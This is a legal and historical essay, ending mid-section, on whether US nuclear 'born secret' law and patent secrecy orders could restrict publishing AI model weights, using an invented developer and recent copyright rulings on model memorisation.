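# Nuclear "born secret" law and patent secrecy orders as ways to control AI model weights

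## Two laws that make private information secret, and what model weights are

In the United States, the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A private company may usually publish what it works out for itself with its own money. Two statutes are exceptions. The Atomic Energy Act puts information about nuclear weapons under legal control from the moment anyone creates it, a doctrine lawyers call "born secret" or "born classified". The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. Both laws date from the first years of the Cold War, when the secrets that worried Congress were in blueprints and laboratory reports. Whether either law could stop a company from publishing an AI model depends partly on the nature of the model's weights, the file of numbers that the company would publish.

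### What weights are, and why publishing them is final

A large language model produces text by running its input through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a large model has billions of them. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. At the end, the developer has a file of the trained weights. Someone with that file and enough computing power can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves.

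Someone who opens a model's weights file sees only numbers. What the model learned from its training text is spread across them, and the usual way to find out what it can produce is to run it and give it prompts. A developer can therefore publish the file without knowing everything a user could get out of it. Secrecy law doesn't fit this situation well, because it developed around articles and patent applications that an official could read.

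A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send questions and get answers, and the company can filter both, close an account or take the model down. In an open-weight release, the company posts the weights for anyone to download, and filters on its servers don't affect copies running on other people's machines. Zhang and Henderson base much of their legal distinction between open and closed models on this difference in *AI “Born Secret”?*, which discusses how the Atomic Energy Act might apply to AI.

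They also stress that nobody can take a release back. The company can delete its download page, but it can't delete other people's copies. It may not know who has them, and every holder can make more. A court can order the company to stop distributing the file, but that does little once others have copies. Any law meant to keep a weights file secret therefore has to apply before the release.

### Ordinary classification and where it stops

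The everyday system, the one behind the stamps Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, rests on the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It was still the governing text in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). (ISOO is the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system.)

Information becomes classified under the order only if four conditions are met. An official with written authority to classify must decide to classify it. The government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The information must concern one of the listed subjects. And the official must conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt, the official is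 supposed to leave the information unclassified.

An AI model that can help with weapons fits the order's list of subjects, which includes the development of weapons of mass destruction and scientific and technological matters relating to national security. But the order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. This limit appears both as a condition of classifying and in the definition of "information", so a weights file that a company trained by itself is not "information" under the order. The same limit applies to the rule on compilations, which lets officials classify a collection of harmless items if the collection reveals something that the separate items do not. The items must be government information, even though the rule otherwise seems to suit a model that pieces things together.

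President Carter's earlier order, issued in 1978, stated the limit more bluntly. As quoted in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), it barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, unless the product drew on classified information that the developer had already seen.

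The answer changes for government contractors and grantees. If they produce something that seems to need classification, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide. Weights trained for the government on its own secrets would very likely meet the ownership condition. According to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, the department would train copies of commercial models in a secure data centre and would remain the only owner of the training data. The AI guidance that ISOO (2026) issued in March covers agencies and what their staff may put into AI systems, but it does not cover a private developer's own model. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that a June 2026 order encourages developers to give officials 30 days of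 early access. That access would not obviously amount to government control.

The 2009 order leaves nuclear weapons information to the Atomic Energy Act, and the 1978 order did not change the Invention Secrecy Act. These are the two laws under which private work can become secret without belonging to the government.

### The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954

The scientists doing nuclear research in the United States were the first to keep it secret. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues in America, Britain and France to withhold their results in February 1939, weeks after German chemists had split the uranium atom. The attempt failed that year, partly because he could not persuade the French group. In April 1940 the scientists raised the matter with a government committee. An admiral attending as an observer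 suggested that they impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. That June another physicist, Gregory Breit, set up a review that sent sensitive papers to a small group of researchers and delayed publishing them.

One of the papers they held back reported a measurement on graphite. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to a different material that they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently had its scientists read the American result. University physicists had started this work before the government had a bomb project, so a rule based on government ownership would not have covered much of it.

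Senator McMahon's first draft of a peacetime atomic energy law, from December 1945, left basic science free and restricted only the technical information related to it. Congress found it very hard to separate the two. In early 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada, and members already doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough. The Act that became law on 1 August 1946 controlled nearly all atomic energy information. It called this information Restricted Data, a category that covers weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material for power.

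Restricted Data differs from ordinary classified information in two ways. First, information that fits the statutory definition is secret from its origin without any official having to act, and the government's only power over its status is to release it. Second, the law applies regardless of who created or owns the information. As Quist reads the Act, a private person commits no offence by producing Restricted Data but may not pass it to anyone who lacks authorisation. He notes the odd result that someone without a security clearance could create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

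Congress may not have meant the law to cover private work, although the phrase "born secret" suggests that it did. A law review article that the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted in 1980 concedes that the definition of Restricted Data is broad enough to cover such work, but finds considerable evidence that Congress thought of Restricted Data as something the government owned and controlled. Officials have read the definition broadly. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then ran the programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed, and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. When another magazine, *The Progressive*, refused a similar request in 1979, the government sued. According to Quist, this is the only lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private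 party who refused to comply.

Congress replaced the 1946 Act in 1954, mainly so that American industry could build power reactors and friendly countries could share in the technology. The new Act also made it easier to release information. The Commission had been allowed to release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defence and security, but now it could release whatever posed no "undue risk", a standard that left more room for judgement. The definition of restricted data hardly changed, however, and atomic energy information was still born secret.

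### Patent secrecy from 1917 to 1951

Quist calls the 1946 Act the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information, though patent secrecy is older, if it counts as such a programme. In 1917 Congress gave the Commissioner of Patents a wartime power to keep an invention secret and withhold the patent until the war ended, if publication might help the enemy or harm the national defence. Congress removed the wartime condition in 1940, while the country was still at peace.

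People in government noticed gaps in the new power early. The House Committee on Government Operations found an unsigned document from February 1941 in the files of the military board that advised the Patent Office. It noted that an inventor who had not yet received a secrecy order could apply for a patent abroad, send a description abroad, or publish a description at home. It also suggested that controlling published information might amount to indirect control of the press, but did not recommend doing so. In August 1941 Congress required a licence for foreign applications and set a penalty of up to $10,000 or two years in prison for knowingly violating a secrecy order. It did not address inventors who published before receiving an order.

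Secrecy orders then became routine during the war. The number in force rose from 727 in mid-December 1941 to 8,293 at the end of 1944. The policy was to order secrecy when in doubt, on an army patent officer's theory that one patent issued by mistake might do more damage than a hundred applications kept secret needlessly. In September 1945 the Secretary of Commerce told the Secretary of War that most of the roughly 8,000 outstanding orders covered inventions with commercial as well as military value. A general release took effect that November, and 799 orders remained at the end of the year.

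In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The existing secrecy power would lapse when the state of war formally ended, and within weeks of the announcement the Defense Department was treating a peacetime law as urgent. At a House hearing in 1951, Representative Edwin Willis, who supported the bill, said that nobody would object to secrecy for something like an atomic weapon, but that the bill went much further. It would also cover inventions like a wartime paint he remembered, which had let ships stay at sea for 18 months. The Navy witness who opened the hearing asked Congress to drop the bill's one-year limit on peacetime orders, because his wartime board had tried yearly reviews and never had the staff for them. A witness for the patent lawyers called a peacetime secrecy order "a drastic thing" and wanted each order to expire after a year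 unless the government reviewed the case again.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 kept the one-year limit on secrecy orders but largely suspended it, by letting orders last without review through any national emergency the President declared and for six months afterwards. Truman had declared an emergency in December 1950, and for this purpose it ran until March 1979. The number of orders rose from 3,435 in the summer of 1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, and stayed above 4,000 for the next two decades. The committee concluded in 1980 that Congress had never stated a rationale for invention secrecy in peacetime.

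### Two questions and an invented developer

Whether these laws can control AI weights involves two questions. The first is whether the Atomic Energy Act or the Invention Secrecy Act already covers a weights file, which depends on the text of the statutes and how officials and courts have used them. The second is whether Congress should copy either act if it wants a new law for AI. The answers can differ. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may well apply to some models already, but they doubt whether restricting information is the right tool, given that a magazine writer and an undergraduate each came into conflict with the Act in the 1970s by combining public material. Conversely, a statute that doesn't cover weights at all might still contain a procedure worth copying.

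An invented American company, Marlow, can serve as a test case for both laws. Marlow has no government contract and has trained a large language model entirely on public text. The model's weights are not yet public, but Marlow plans to publish them in 21 days for anyone to download. A tester now reports that the model may be able to combine separately published pieces of nuclear weapons information in one answer, but has not confirmed that it can.

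## Deciding whether information is Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data in one sentence, and that definition determines whether the kind of answer that worries Marlow's tester would qualify. The Department of Energy, which took over this work in 1977, applies the definition through the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018, 10 CFR Part 1045). The regulation doesn't quite match the definition, and the difference matters most for private work.

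### The definition in the Act

The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data, at 42 U.S.C. 2014(y), covers "all data concerning" three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material; and the use of special nuclear material to produce energy. It excludes data that officials have declassified or removed from the category under section 142 of the Act.

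The phrase "all data concerning" is very broad. The definition applies regardless of who created or owns the data, whether a library already has it, or whether its release would do any harm.

The weapons part of the definition is most likely to affect Marlow. Quist points out that the 1946 text mentioned only the manufacture and utilisation of weapons, and that Congress added "design" in 1954. A written explanation of how a weapon works can therefore fall within the definition even if nobody intends to build one.

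Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233, uranium enriched in the isotopes that sustain a chain reaction, and anything else the regulator adds to the list. Data on producing it includes methods of enriching uranium. The 1946 Act used the term "fissionable material", and Congress changed it mainly so that the category could include fuel for fusion reactors.

The part of the definition about energy would cover an ordinary civilian power station if officials had never released any information. In August 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission lifted its restrictions on mathematics, instruments and much of physics and biology, but its remaining limits ruled out unclassified work on reactors. People can publish on civilian reactors today because officials later released the information, not because Congress narrowed the definition.

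The exclusion also depends on an official act. Under Part 1045, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information, although officials will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. A published fact can therefore still be Restricted Data. Even though Marlow trained its model entirely on public text, the model's answers may still fall within the definition.

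### How the Department of Energy decides

The Director of the Department's Office of Classification normally decides whether new information is Restricted Data. To classify it as such, the Director must find that it falls within the statutory definition and that its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defence and security.

The definition contains no such test of harm. The Act mentions undue risk only as the standard for releasing data that is already restricted. The 1998 version of the rule barred officials from classifying information if there was significant doubt about the need. Quist questioned whether the Act allows that discretion, since anything within the definition is restricted automatically. The current rule keeps the doubt test, but it also presumes that new information within the definition is classified until the Director decides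 whether it needs to be.

The Director begins by ruling out improper reasons for secrecy. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, to prevent embarrassment or to restrain competition. They also may not withhold information that bears solely on the environment or on health and safety. The Director then consults two lists of presumptions, six for classified subjects and fourteen for unclassified ones. The main contrasts are these:

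| Subject | Presumed to be Restricted Data | Presumed unclassified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear explosives | Detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions, including those of retired weapons | Generic effects of nuclear weapons; the fact that weapons have safety features |
| Materials | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if they are mainly useful for weapons work | Properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys and compounds at standard temperature and pressure |
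| Production of nuclear material | Details of critical steps or components | General descriptions of processes and theory of operation |
| Reactors | Features of military reactors that civilian power reactors do not share or need | Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except uranium enrichment technologies |
| Science | No general presumption | Basic science, including mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and engineering |

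These presumptions are only starting points. A general account by Marlow's model of how a production process works would be presumed unclassified, while details of a critical component would be presumed classified. The lists do not specify how much detail an answer must contain before the presumption changes.

Finally, the Director weighs seven criteria. Four concern whether releasing the information could help someone develop countermeasures against American weapons, help other countries seeking nuclear weapons, help terrorists, or damage foreign relations. Another two concern the benefits of release, one to public discussion and the economy and the other to the government's own programmes. The last is whether the information is so widely known, or so readily apparent to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would cast doubt on the classification system's credibility. The rule doesn't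 specify how to weigh these criteria against each other. If the Director still has significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information stays unclassified.

A person trained as a classifier marks most documents without involving the Director, by comparing them with a classification guide that lists which facts about a subject are secret. If no guide covers the subject, the agency sends the document to the Director, who has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance applies and 90 days to report a new decision. Until then, the agency must protect the document as at least Secret.

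Under a separate procedure for privately generated information, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify it. The decision must be in writing, and neither official can delegate it. The Department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice need not give details, and it must protect the private party's interests as well as national security. The section on private information sets no deadline for these steps.

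Part 1045 also appears to require Marlow to seek review before publishing. It applies to anyone who generates information that could be Restricted Data. Anyone who intends to publish material that may contain such data must first have the Department or an official with delegated authority review it. But it's doubtful that the Department can enforce this duty against a company that has never had access to classified information. In 1980 the Department's witnesses told the House Committee on Government Operations that the Act doesn't prohibit mere possession of Restricted Data, and that requiring private researchers to submit work before publication was a particularly complex problem. The committee concluded that the government could not make private citizens submit their data for clearance.

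Section 146(b) of the Act also denies the Department any power to restrict information beyond what a statute grants. Unless a breach of Part 1045 leads to misclassification, the rule provides only for administrative sanctions, such as reprimand, suspension and termination. These have little effect on a company outside the government. Disclosing Restricted Data, however, can be a crime.

Anyone relying on the exact wording of Part 1045 should check the latest edition. The online text of 9 July 2026 was marked as changed within the previous two weeks, although the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations were the same on 6 August.

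### Data that leaves the category

Section 142 lets officials take data out of the Restricted Data category in more than one way, and only full declassification makes it public.

Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. It is information that the Departments of Energy and Defense have jointly moved out of the Restricted Data category. To do this, they must agree that it relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons and that the ordinary classification system can protect it adequately. The move lets soldiers use the information with their military clearances. A parallel category covers information about other countries' nuclear programmes that intelligence agencies need to use.

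For decades, officials who moved data into these categories could not move it back without new legislation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*, Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress in August 2011 to change this. He wrote that some Formerly Restricted Data contained sensitive design information that needed the stricter protection given to Restricted Data. Part 1045 now treats section 142 as allowing the two departments to return Formerly Restricted Data to the Restricted Data category. They must jointly decide that the original reason for moving the information no longer applies and that returning it serves national security.

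In 1980 the Department's deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, doubted that officials could restrict information again after fully declassifying it. He wrote that the Act did not mention such a power, and that one declassification decision can change the status of thousands of documents, which may soon become public. But the Director may classify *new* information in a field that officials have already declassified, unless that information has spread widely in the open literature. If Marlow's model worked out an unpublished detail in such a field, the earlier declassification would not necessarily prevent the Director from classifying it.

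In 1981 Congress added a weaker control, called Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, after officials had come to regret some earlier releases, partly because of India's 1974 nuclear test. It covers certain facility designs, security measures and weapons information that was once Restricted Data. The Department can limit the spread of this information if disclosure could reasonably be expected to have a significant adverse effect by making illegal weapons production, theft or sabotage significantly more likely. Congress narrowed the category to defence programmes in 1983. As Quist describes the Department's regulations, they apply only to government information and exclude documents already widely available to the public. Neither limit is in the statute. Under those regulations, the category would not cover text that Marlow's model produced from public sources.

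### The dispute over "born secret"

The Act never uses the phrases "born secret" or "born classified". As Quist notes, it doesn't call Restricted Data classified either. Readers infer that the data is classified from the power the Act grants to declassify it.

The Department nevertheless holds that the born-secret reading covers private work as well as its own. In the 1979 *Progressive* case, government lawyers argued that Congress had wanted such information "classified at birth" to keep it from getting out before officials had assessed it. A year later the Department told the House committee that the concept was as vital in an era of proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the Second World War. The Attorney General had given this view support in 1947, writing to the Commission that there was "considerable indication" that Congress meant to cover atomic development "whether under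 government sponsorship or otherwise".

The committee's account suggests that the doctrine grew out of wartime practice. It relies heavily on a study of the doctrine's origins that Richard Hewlett, the Department's chief historian, did for the committee in 1980. Everything about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was secret from the start. When the Commission took over in 1947, it inherited hundreds of thousands of documents that someone would have to review before release. It adopted "born classified" as a working assumption without ever using the term. During the 1950s it imposed secrecy on companies through their contracts, and so avoided deciding what would happen if a private person created Restricted Data independently.

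The problem was also unlikely to arise under the 1946 Act, because the government owned nearly all the fissionable material in the country and controlled the work done with it. Most new atomic information therefore came from the government's own facilities. Inventors of conventional weapons, by contrast, often worked privately and then tried to sell their ideas to the government.

The House committee reserved formal judgement on this part of its inquiry because it was still waiting for documents from the *Progressive* case. But it wrote that the findings cast doubt on the "fitness and fairness" of classification practices, and warned that the Department could be left with a virtually unenforceable Act. The press lawyer Floyd Abrams testified that if he disclosed an idea to a friend, it would be intolerable for the government to claim that the idea had always been restricted. The magazine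 had made a related argument about fair notice. A citizen cannot easily tell what falls within the definition and what officials have since declassified. This is even harder for outsiders because many classification guides are secret, and agencies must limit even the unclassified ones to people with a need to know.

The Department has the better argument on the wording alone. Congress kept the broad definition in 1954, when it was opening the field to private industry, and added no exception for private work. The history weakens the claim that Congress deliberately chose to cover private work, but to exclude it, a court would still have to find a way to read "all data" as "all government data".

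The current rule leaves the point open. It provides that the Department "may classify" privately generated information, which suggests that the information isn't secret until the Secretary signs. On the Department's traditional reading, the signature only confirms a status the information already had. Marlow would break no rule about Restricted Data by publishing before the Secretary acts if the first reading is right, but on the Department's reading it may be disclosing Restricted Data from the first download. A regulation can't repeal part of a statute, so Marlow would be unwise to rely on the more lenient reading.

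### Private creators, and one government experiment

In 1964 the government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named for the next, or "nth", country that might acquire the bomb. It asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from public literature. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. The experiment is good evidence that public facts can be combined into something a government would want to protect. But the physicists worked for a government laboratory, so the government could control their results like any other work done there, and nobody had to decide whether the same design would have been secret if they had produced it at home.

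John Aristotle Phillips came closer to testing that. In 1976, as a Princeton undergraduate, he wrote a paper on the design of an atomic bomb using publicly available textbooks and government documents. Popular accounts add that the FBI took the paper and that the government classified it, but the claim about classification is doubtful. On the born-secret reading, the paper could have been Restricted Data as soon as he typed it, without any official action, and some accounts may mean no more than that. The evidence that an official formally classified it is thin. Quist's list of controversies over private Restricted Data does not include Phillips. That omission doesn't disprove the claim, because no rule in 1976 required officials to announce such a decision, and the Department published its first regulations on the subject only in 1998. Either way, his case is a weak precedent for classifying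 a private person's work.

The clearest example involves SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a uranium enrichment method developed by an Australian company, Silex Systems. According to Quist, the Secretary of Energy determined on 26 June 2001 that certain privately generated information about SILEX was Restricted Data. This was the first use of the 1998 rule on private information. The information fell under the part of the definition that covers the production of special nuclear material, so the determination did not depend on any link to weapons design.

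Enrichment research is also an exception to the idea that information is secret from birth. Under procedures dating from 1967 and 1972, researchers could work openly on new separation methods, other than gaseous diffusion and centrifuges, until the work showed a reasonable potential for separating practical quantities of nuclear material. Quist says such information becomes classified in "adolescence". The Department evidently found it workable to wait until a line of research showed some capability, even though the definition covers "all data" from the start.

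Private companies have usually complied when the government intervened. In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop centrifuge research that they had received government permits to begin, and all four did. An enrichment company generally needs the government's permission to operate, which gives it a strong reason to cooperate. Marlow doesn't need a nuclear licence to publish a file, so how enrichment companies responded isn't a good guide to how an AI company would.

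### How public facts can become a secret

Marlow's model learned from published text, so any claim that its answers are secret will probably depend on how it combines facts. Part 1045 allows for such claims under "association" and "compilation".

Association applies when two or more unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, form a classified statement. For example, a published budget might list a project by its code name, and a published brochure might describe a facility. The statement that the code name belongs to the facility could be secret even though neither document is. A person trained as a classifier may classify a document on this ground.

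A compilation is a large number of often similar items whose selection, arrangement or completeness can add enough value to justify secrecy. A classifier needs a guide that covers the particular compilation, and without one the Director has to decide. Officials never mark individual paragraphs of such a document as secret or unclassified. The secret is in the whole collection, so deleting a single sentence may not remove it.

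The definition partly supports this approach, because a connection between two facts can itself be "data concerning" weapons design. The government relied on that idea in the *Progressive* case, and the judge agreed that the writer's skill in selecting and assembling information mattered even if some of the pieces were public. A court reasoned similarly in *Lesar v. Department of Justice* (1978). A researcher argued that names the government had deleted from records on the murder of Martin Luther King were public because he could work them out. The court said that an expert's ability to piece information together doesn't put the answer in the public domain.

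*United States v. Heine* (1945) supports the other side. Heine sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry that he had compiled from magazines, catalogues, conversations with factory workers and exhibits at the New York World's Fair. The appeals court overturned his espionage conviction, and stressed that anyone willing to "find, sift and collate" the material could have obtained it lawfully. The facts of *Heine* are closer to Marlow's situation than those of *Lesar*, which was about what the government had to release from its own files. But Heine was charged under the espionage law, which has no equivalent of the "all data" definition. The House committee found that courts had decided such questions case by case and had produced no general rule.

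Abrams told the committee that he would support a clear exception for information in the public domain, based on how widely known the information was. The Act's exclusion still depends on an official releasing the information.

### Applying the procedure to an answer from Marlow's model

Suppose the tester prompts the model and gets a page of text that draws on a dozen publications and describes a feature of nuclear weapons design. The page concerns one of the subjects in the definition, and Marlow's private funding and public training data don't exclude it.

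The page's accuracy may matter. Part 1045 defines information as facts, data or knowledge, so a convincing but wrong description written by a language model might not qualify. But Marlow would struggle to check the page's accuracy, because an expert without access to Restricted Data might not know whether it is right, and one with access is not allowed to confirm the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature.

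The company would next need to know whether officials had released everything on the page. The exclusion would apply if they had released both the individual facts and the connection between them. If the connection was new, officials could consider whether it was secret by association. The guides that might settle this are not available to Marlow.

The amount of detail would then matter, because a detailed functional description is presumptively Restricted Data. The risk that it would help another country or a terrorist counts in favour of secrecy. The criterion about widely known information could count against secrecy, particularly if any specialist who read the same publications would notice the connection. AI complicates this criterion because a model that selects the relevant information for an unskilled user makes the combined answer more dangerous than the scattered publications. But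 if several public models can already produce the same page, officials will find it harder to argue that secrecy would still be credible.

Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary could decide to classify the page. Marlow can write to the Office of Classification, but the office aims to answer questions about its policies and procedures within 60 days, and Marlow plans to publish the weights in 21 days. The 30-day and 90-day limits apply to documents that agencies submit. Marlow also can't formally challenge a classification, because only people with access to the data can do so. Anyone may propose that the Department declassify something, but the proposal must describe the information, and in this case the description itself could be sensitive.

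In the meantime, Marlow has reason to keep the page away from colleagues who don't need it. On the Department's reading, the page may already be Restricted Data, and sending it to someone without authorisation may be a disclosure. If the Secretary classifies it, the decision will apply to the information, so it will also cover a differently worded answer with the same content.

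## Finding out whether a weights file contains Restricted Data

If the Secretary of Energy classified the tester's page, that would settle the status of the information on it, but not the status of the weights file, which is what Marlow plans to publish. Whether the file is "data concerning" weapons depends on how the model became able to write the page.

### Four ways a model can come to produce a secret

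The simplest case is a model whose developer trained it on classified documents. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes the Defense Department's plan to do this. Models already used in the department's classified systems can process a secret document to answer a question without any change to their weights, but training would put material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the weights file. The department intends to see first how well the models do with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. Most of the classified material would be ordinary national security information, not Restricted Data, but officials could reason the same way about nuclear documents. They would know what went into the training set and would control the copy, so they could treat the whole file as secret without finding out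 what the model had retained.

A model may also have memorised a secret text that turned up in public training data. A leaked document can remain Restricted Data, and a large enough collection of text from the internet could include one, so Marlow could have this problem without knowing it. The contents of such a document are plainly data concerning weapons. The remaining question is the factual one of whether the model has retained them, and researchers have ways to find out.

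Marlow's tester has reported a different problem, that the model may combine facts from separate publications into a statement that none of them contains. In that case there was no secret text to memorise, and the weights may never have held the connection as such, because the model may work it out only when someone asks. A physicist who has read the public literature but hasn't yet thought about the problem doesn't possess Restricted Data in any ordinary sense, even if she could soon produce some. Marlow could say the same about its file, but the comparison is imperfect because anyone can get an answer from the file in seconds, as often as they like. If a one-line question brings out the connection nearly every time, it makes little practical difference whether the model stored it or worked it out.

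Finally, a model may do no more than help a skilled user reason. For example, an engineer might ask it to check a calculation for her own weapon design or to explain a textbook result. The model's answers need not contain anything secret, since officials presume that basic science is unclassified. Her finished design may well be Restricted Data, but the secret arose during the conversation, and much of it came from her. It's hard to see how "data concerning" weapons could cover such a model's weights without also covering physics textbooks and general mathematical software. Yet this kind of help might be very useful to a capable weapons programme, so the statute may miss an important risk.

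In practice, there is no clear line between combining public facts and helping a user reason. The secret comes from the model when a user types a bare question, but from the user when they supply a dozen specific facts and ask what follows from them. The Act does not specify where, between these two cases, the source changes from the model to the user.

### Zhang and Henderson's distinction between open and closed models

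Zhang and Henderson argue that open weights might be born secret if they contain nuclear information that the public can retrieve. The weights would have that status from the moment training encoded the information, and it might apply to the whole model or only to the weights responsible for the information. But if the developer can prevent the model from communicating the secret, they think perhaps only its outputs would be born secret, not the model itself. This exception would cover a closed model behind a working filter but not an open model.

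The Act defines Restricted Data by its subject, regardless of how well the holder guards it, so a bomb design in a locked safe is still Restricted Data. A test that depends on a model's safeguards therefore fits the statute badly, though it matches the practical danger. Suppose Marlow puts its model on its own servers behind a filter on Monday and posts the same weights file for download on Friday. If Friday's file contains Restricted Data, so did Monday's, because the numbers are identical. The filter affects only whether Marlow is disclosing that data.

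A filter's effectiveness can also change over time. Zhang and Henderson call safeguards added after training "fairly porous". If a closed model's status depended on its filter, the model could become secret when a user found a weakness and stop being secret when the company fixed it. That would be a strange result under a doctrine that treats information as secret from the moment it is created.

Developers have no dependable way to find the weights responsible for one fact and remove them while leaving everything else intact. So a finding that only a few of the weights were secret would, in practice, hold up the release of all of them.

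The distinction between open and closed models works better as a claim about disclosure. A company that releases its weights communicates the file and everything that anyone can later get out of it, while a company with a closed model communicates only the model's answers. On this view, the open and closed files have the same status, but releasing the file carries a greater legal risk.

The harder part of the argument is the claim that a file can contain information that nobody can read in it. An encrypted document is a partly useful comparison. It looks like noise until someone applies the key, yet few people would say it no longer contains the information. But someone encrypted that document on purpose and knows what is in it, while Marlow's engineers put no particular fact into their weights. No American court has ruled on this question under the Atomic Energy Act, but courts in Munich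 and London have ruled on a similar one under copyright law.

### Two copyright courts that disagreed

GEMA, the German society that represents composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs (Hogan Lovells, *GEMA v. OpenAI*). It argued that two of OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost verbatim. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely agreed. It held that memorising the lyrics in the model was an act of reproduction, and that delivering them to a user was another (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

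OpenAI's models store probability values, not a plain copy of the lyrics. According to Hogan Lovells, the Munich Regional Court considered this irrelevant because the models contained the lyrics in a form that could be reproduced. GEMA did not have to show where in the model the lyrics were. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court relied on how easily simple prompts produced the lyrics.

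The same court took this further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled against the music generator Suno. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports the court's test: a stored work is a copy, even if it isn't directly visible, if a simple open-ended prompt can retrieve all of it. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* reports that GEMA entered the original lyrics, title and musical style of six songs but specified nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. The court recognised the originals in the music Suno's models produced, and ruled out coincidence because the songs were so long and complex. Suno blamed the users' prompts, but the court said they were so open that the models had largely determined the results.

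This suggests a way to distinguish a model that produces a secret from one that helps a user reach it. A judge could compare what the user typed with what the model returned, although some cases would still be hard. If an open question is enough to get the secret, it comes from the model, but the model's contribution looks more like ordinary assistance when the user has to supply most of the content.

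The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about weights in November 2025. Getty Images had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and one claim required Getty to show that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the weights were not such a copy and did not store one. In a passage the European Audiovisual Observatory reproduces, she called them "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

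None of these rulings is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and MME (2026) notes that the case could eventually reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. Suno told Music Week that it was considering an appeal (*GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*). The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the "infringing copy" point, as IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports. Getty was due to argue that point in the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

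If Getty wins, the result may look much like Zhang and Henderson's distinction. Stability's weights entered Britain only in the downloadable version of the model, while the web version ran on servers abroad (Taylor Wessing, 2026), so presumably only the download would infringe. That difference would depend on where the file went, since its contents would be the same in both versions. This supports treating Zhang and Henderson's distinction as one about disclosure.

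These rulings don't bind an American court, and copyright is only loosely comparable to Restricted Data. Copyright protects only an author's expression, and it doesn't stop someone from independently writing the same words. Neither limit applies to Restricted Data, at least on the Department of Energy's reading. The Munich approach therefore applies most easily when a model has memorised a secret document, because a court could compare the model's output with the original. It is harder to apply when a model combines public facts, because there is no original and no copying.

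A government lawyer could still borrow the Munich reasoning that a model already contains whatever a simple question reliably brings out of it. Marlow's lawyer would quote the London judge and add that everything the model learned came from public text. Because "all data" is so broad, the Munich approach probably fits the Act better, but it helps the government only if the government can show that the model does output the secret.

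### How much text models memorise

The two courts also considered different models, and memorisation varies a great deal between models. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation of 200 books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download.

Their method starts by cutting a book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. They give the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculate the probability that it will continue with exactly the next 50. That figure is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token, given all the text before it:

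P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, P is only about 0.5%. Exact reproduction is therefore very unlikely unless the model has seen the passage before. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if P was at least 0.1%. To check that chance couldn't produce such results, they also tested the Llama models on books published after the models were trained. In one of these books, a novel, P was less than a trillionth of the threshold for every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations.

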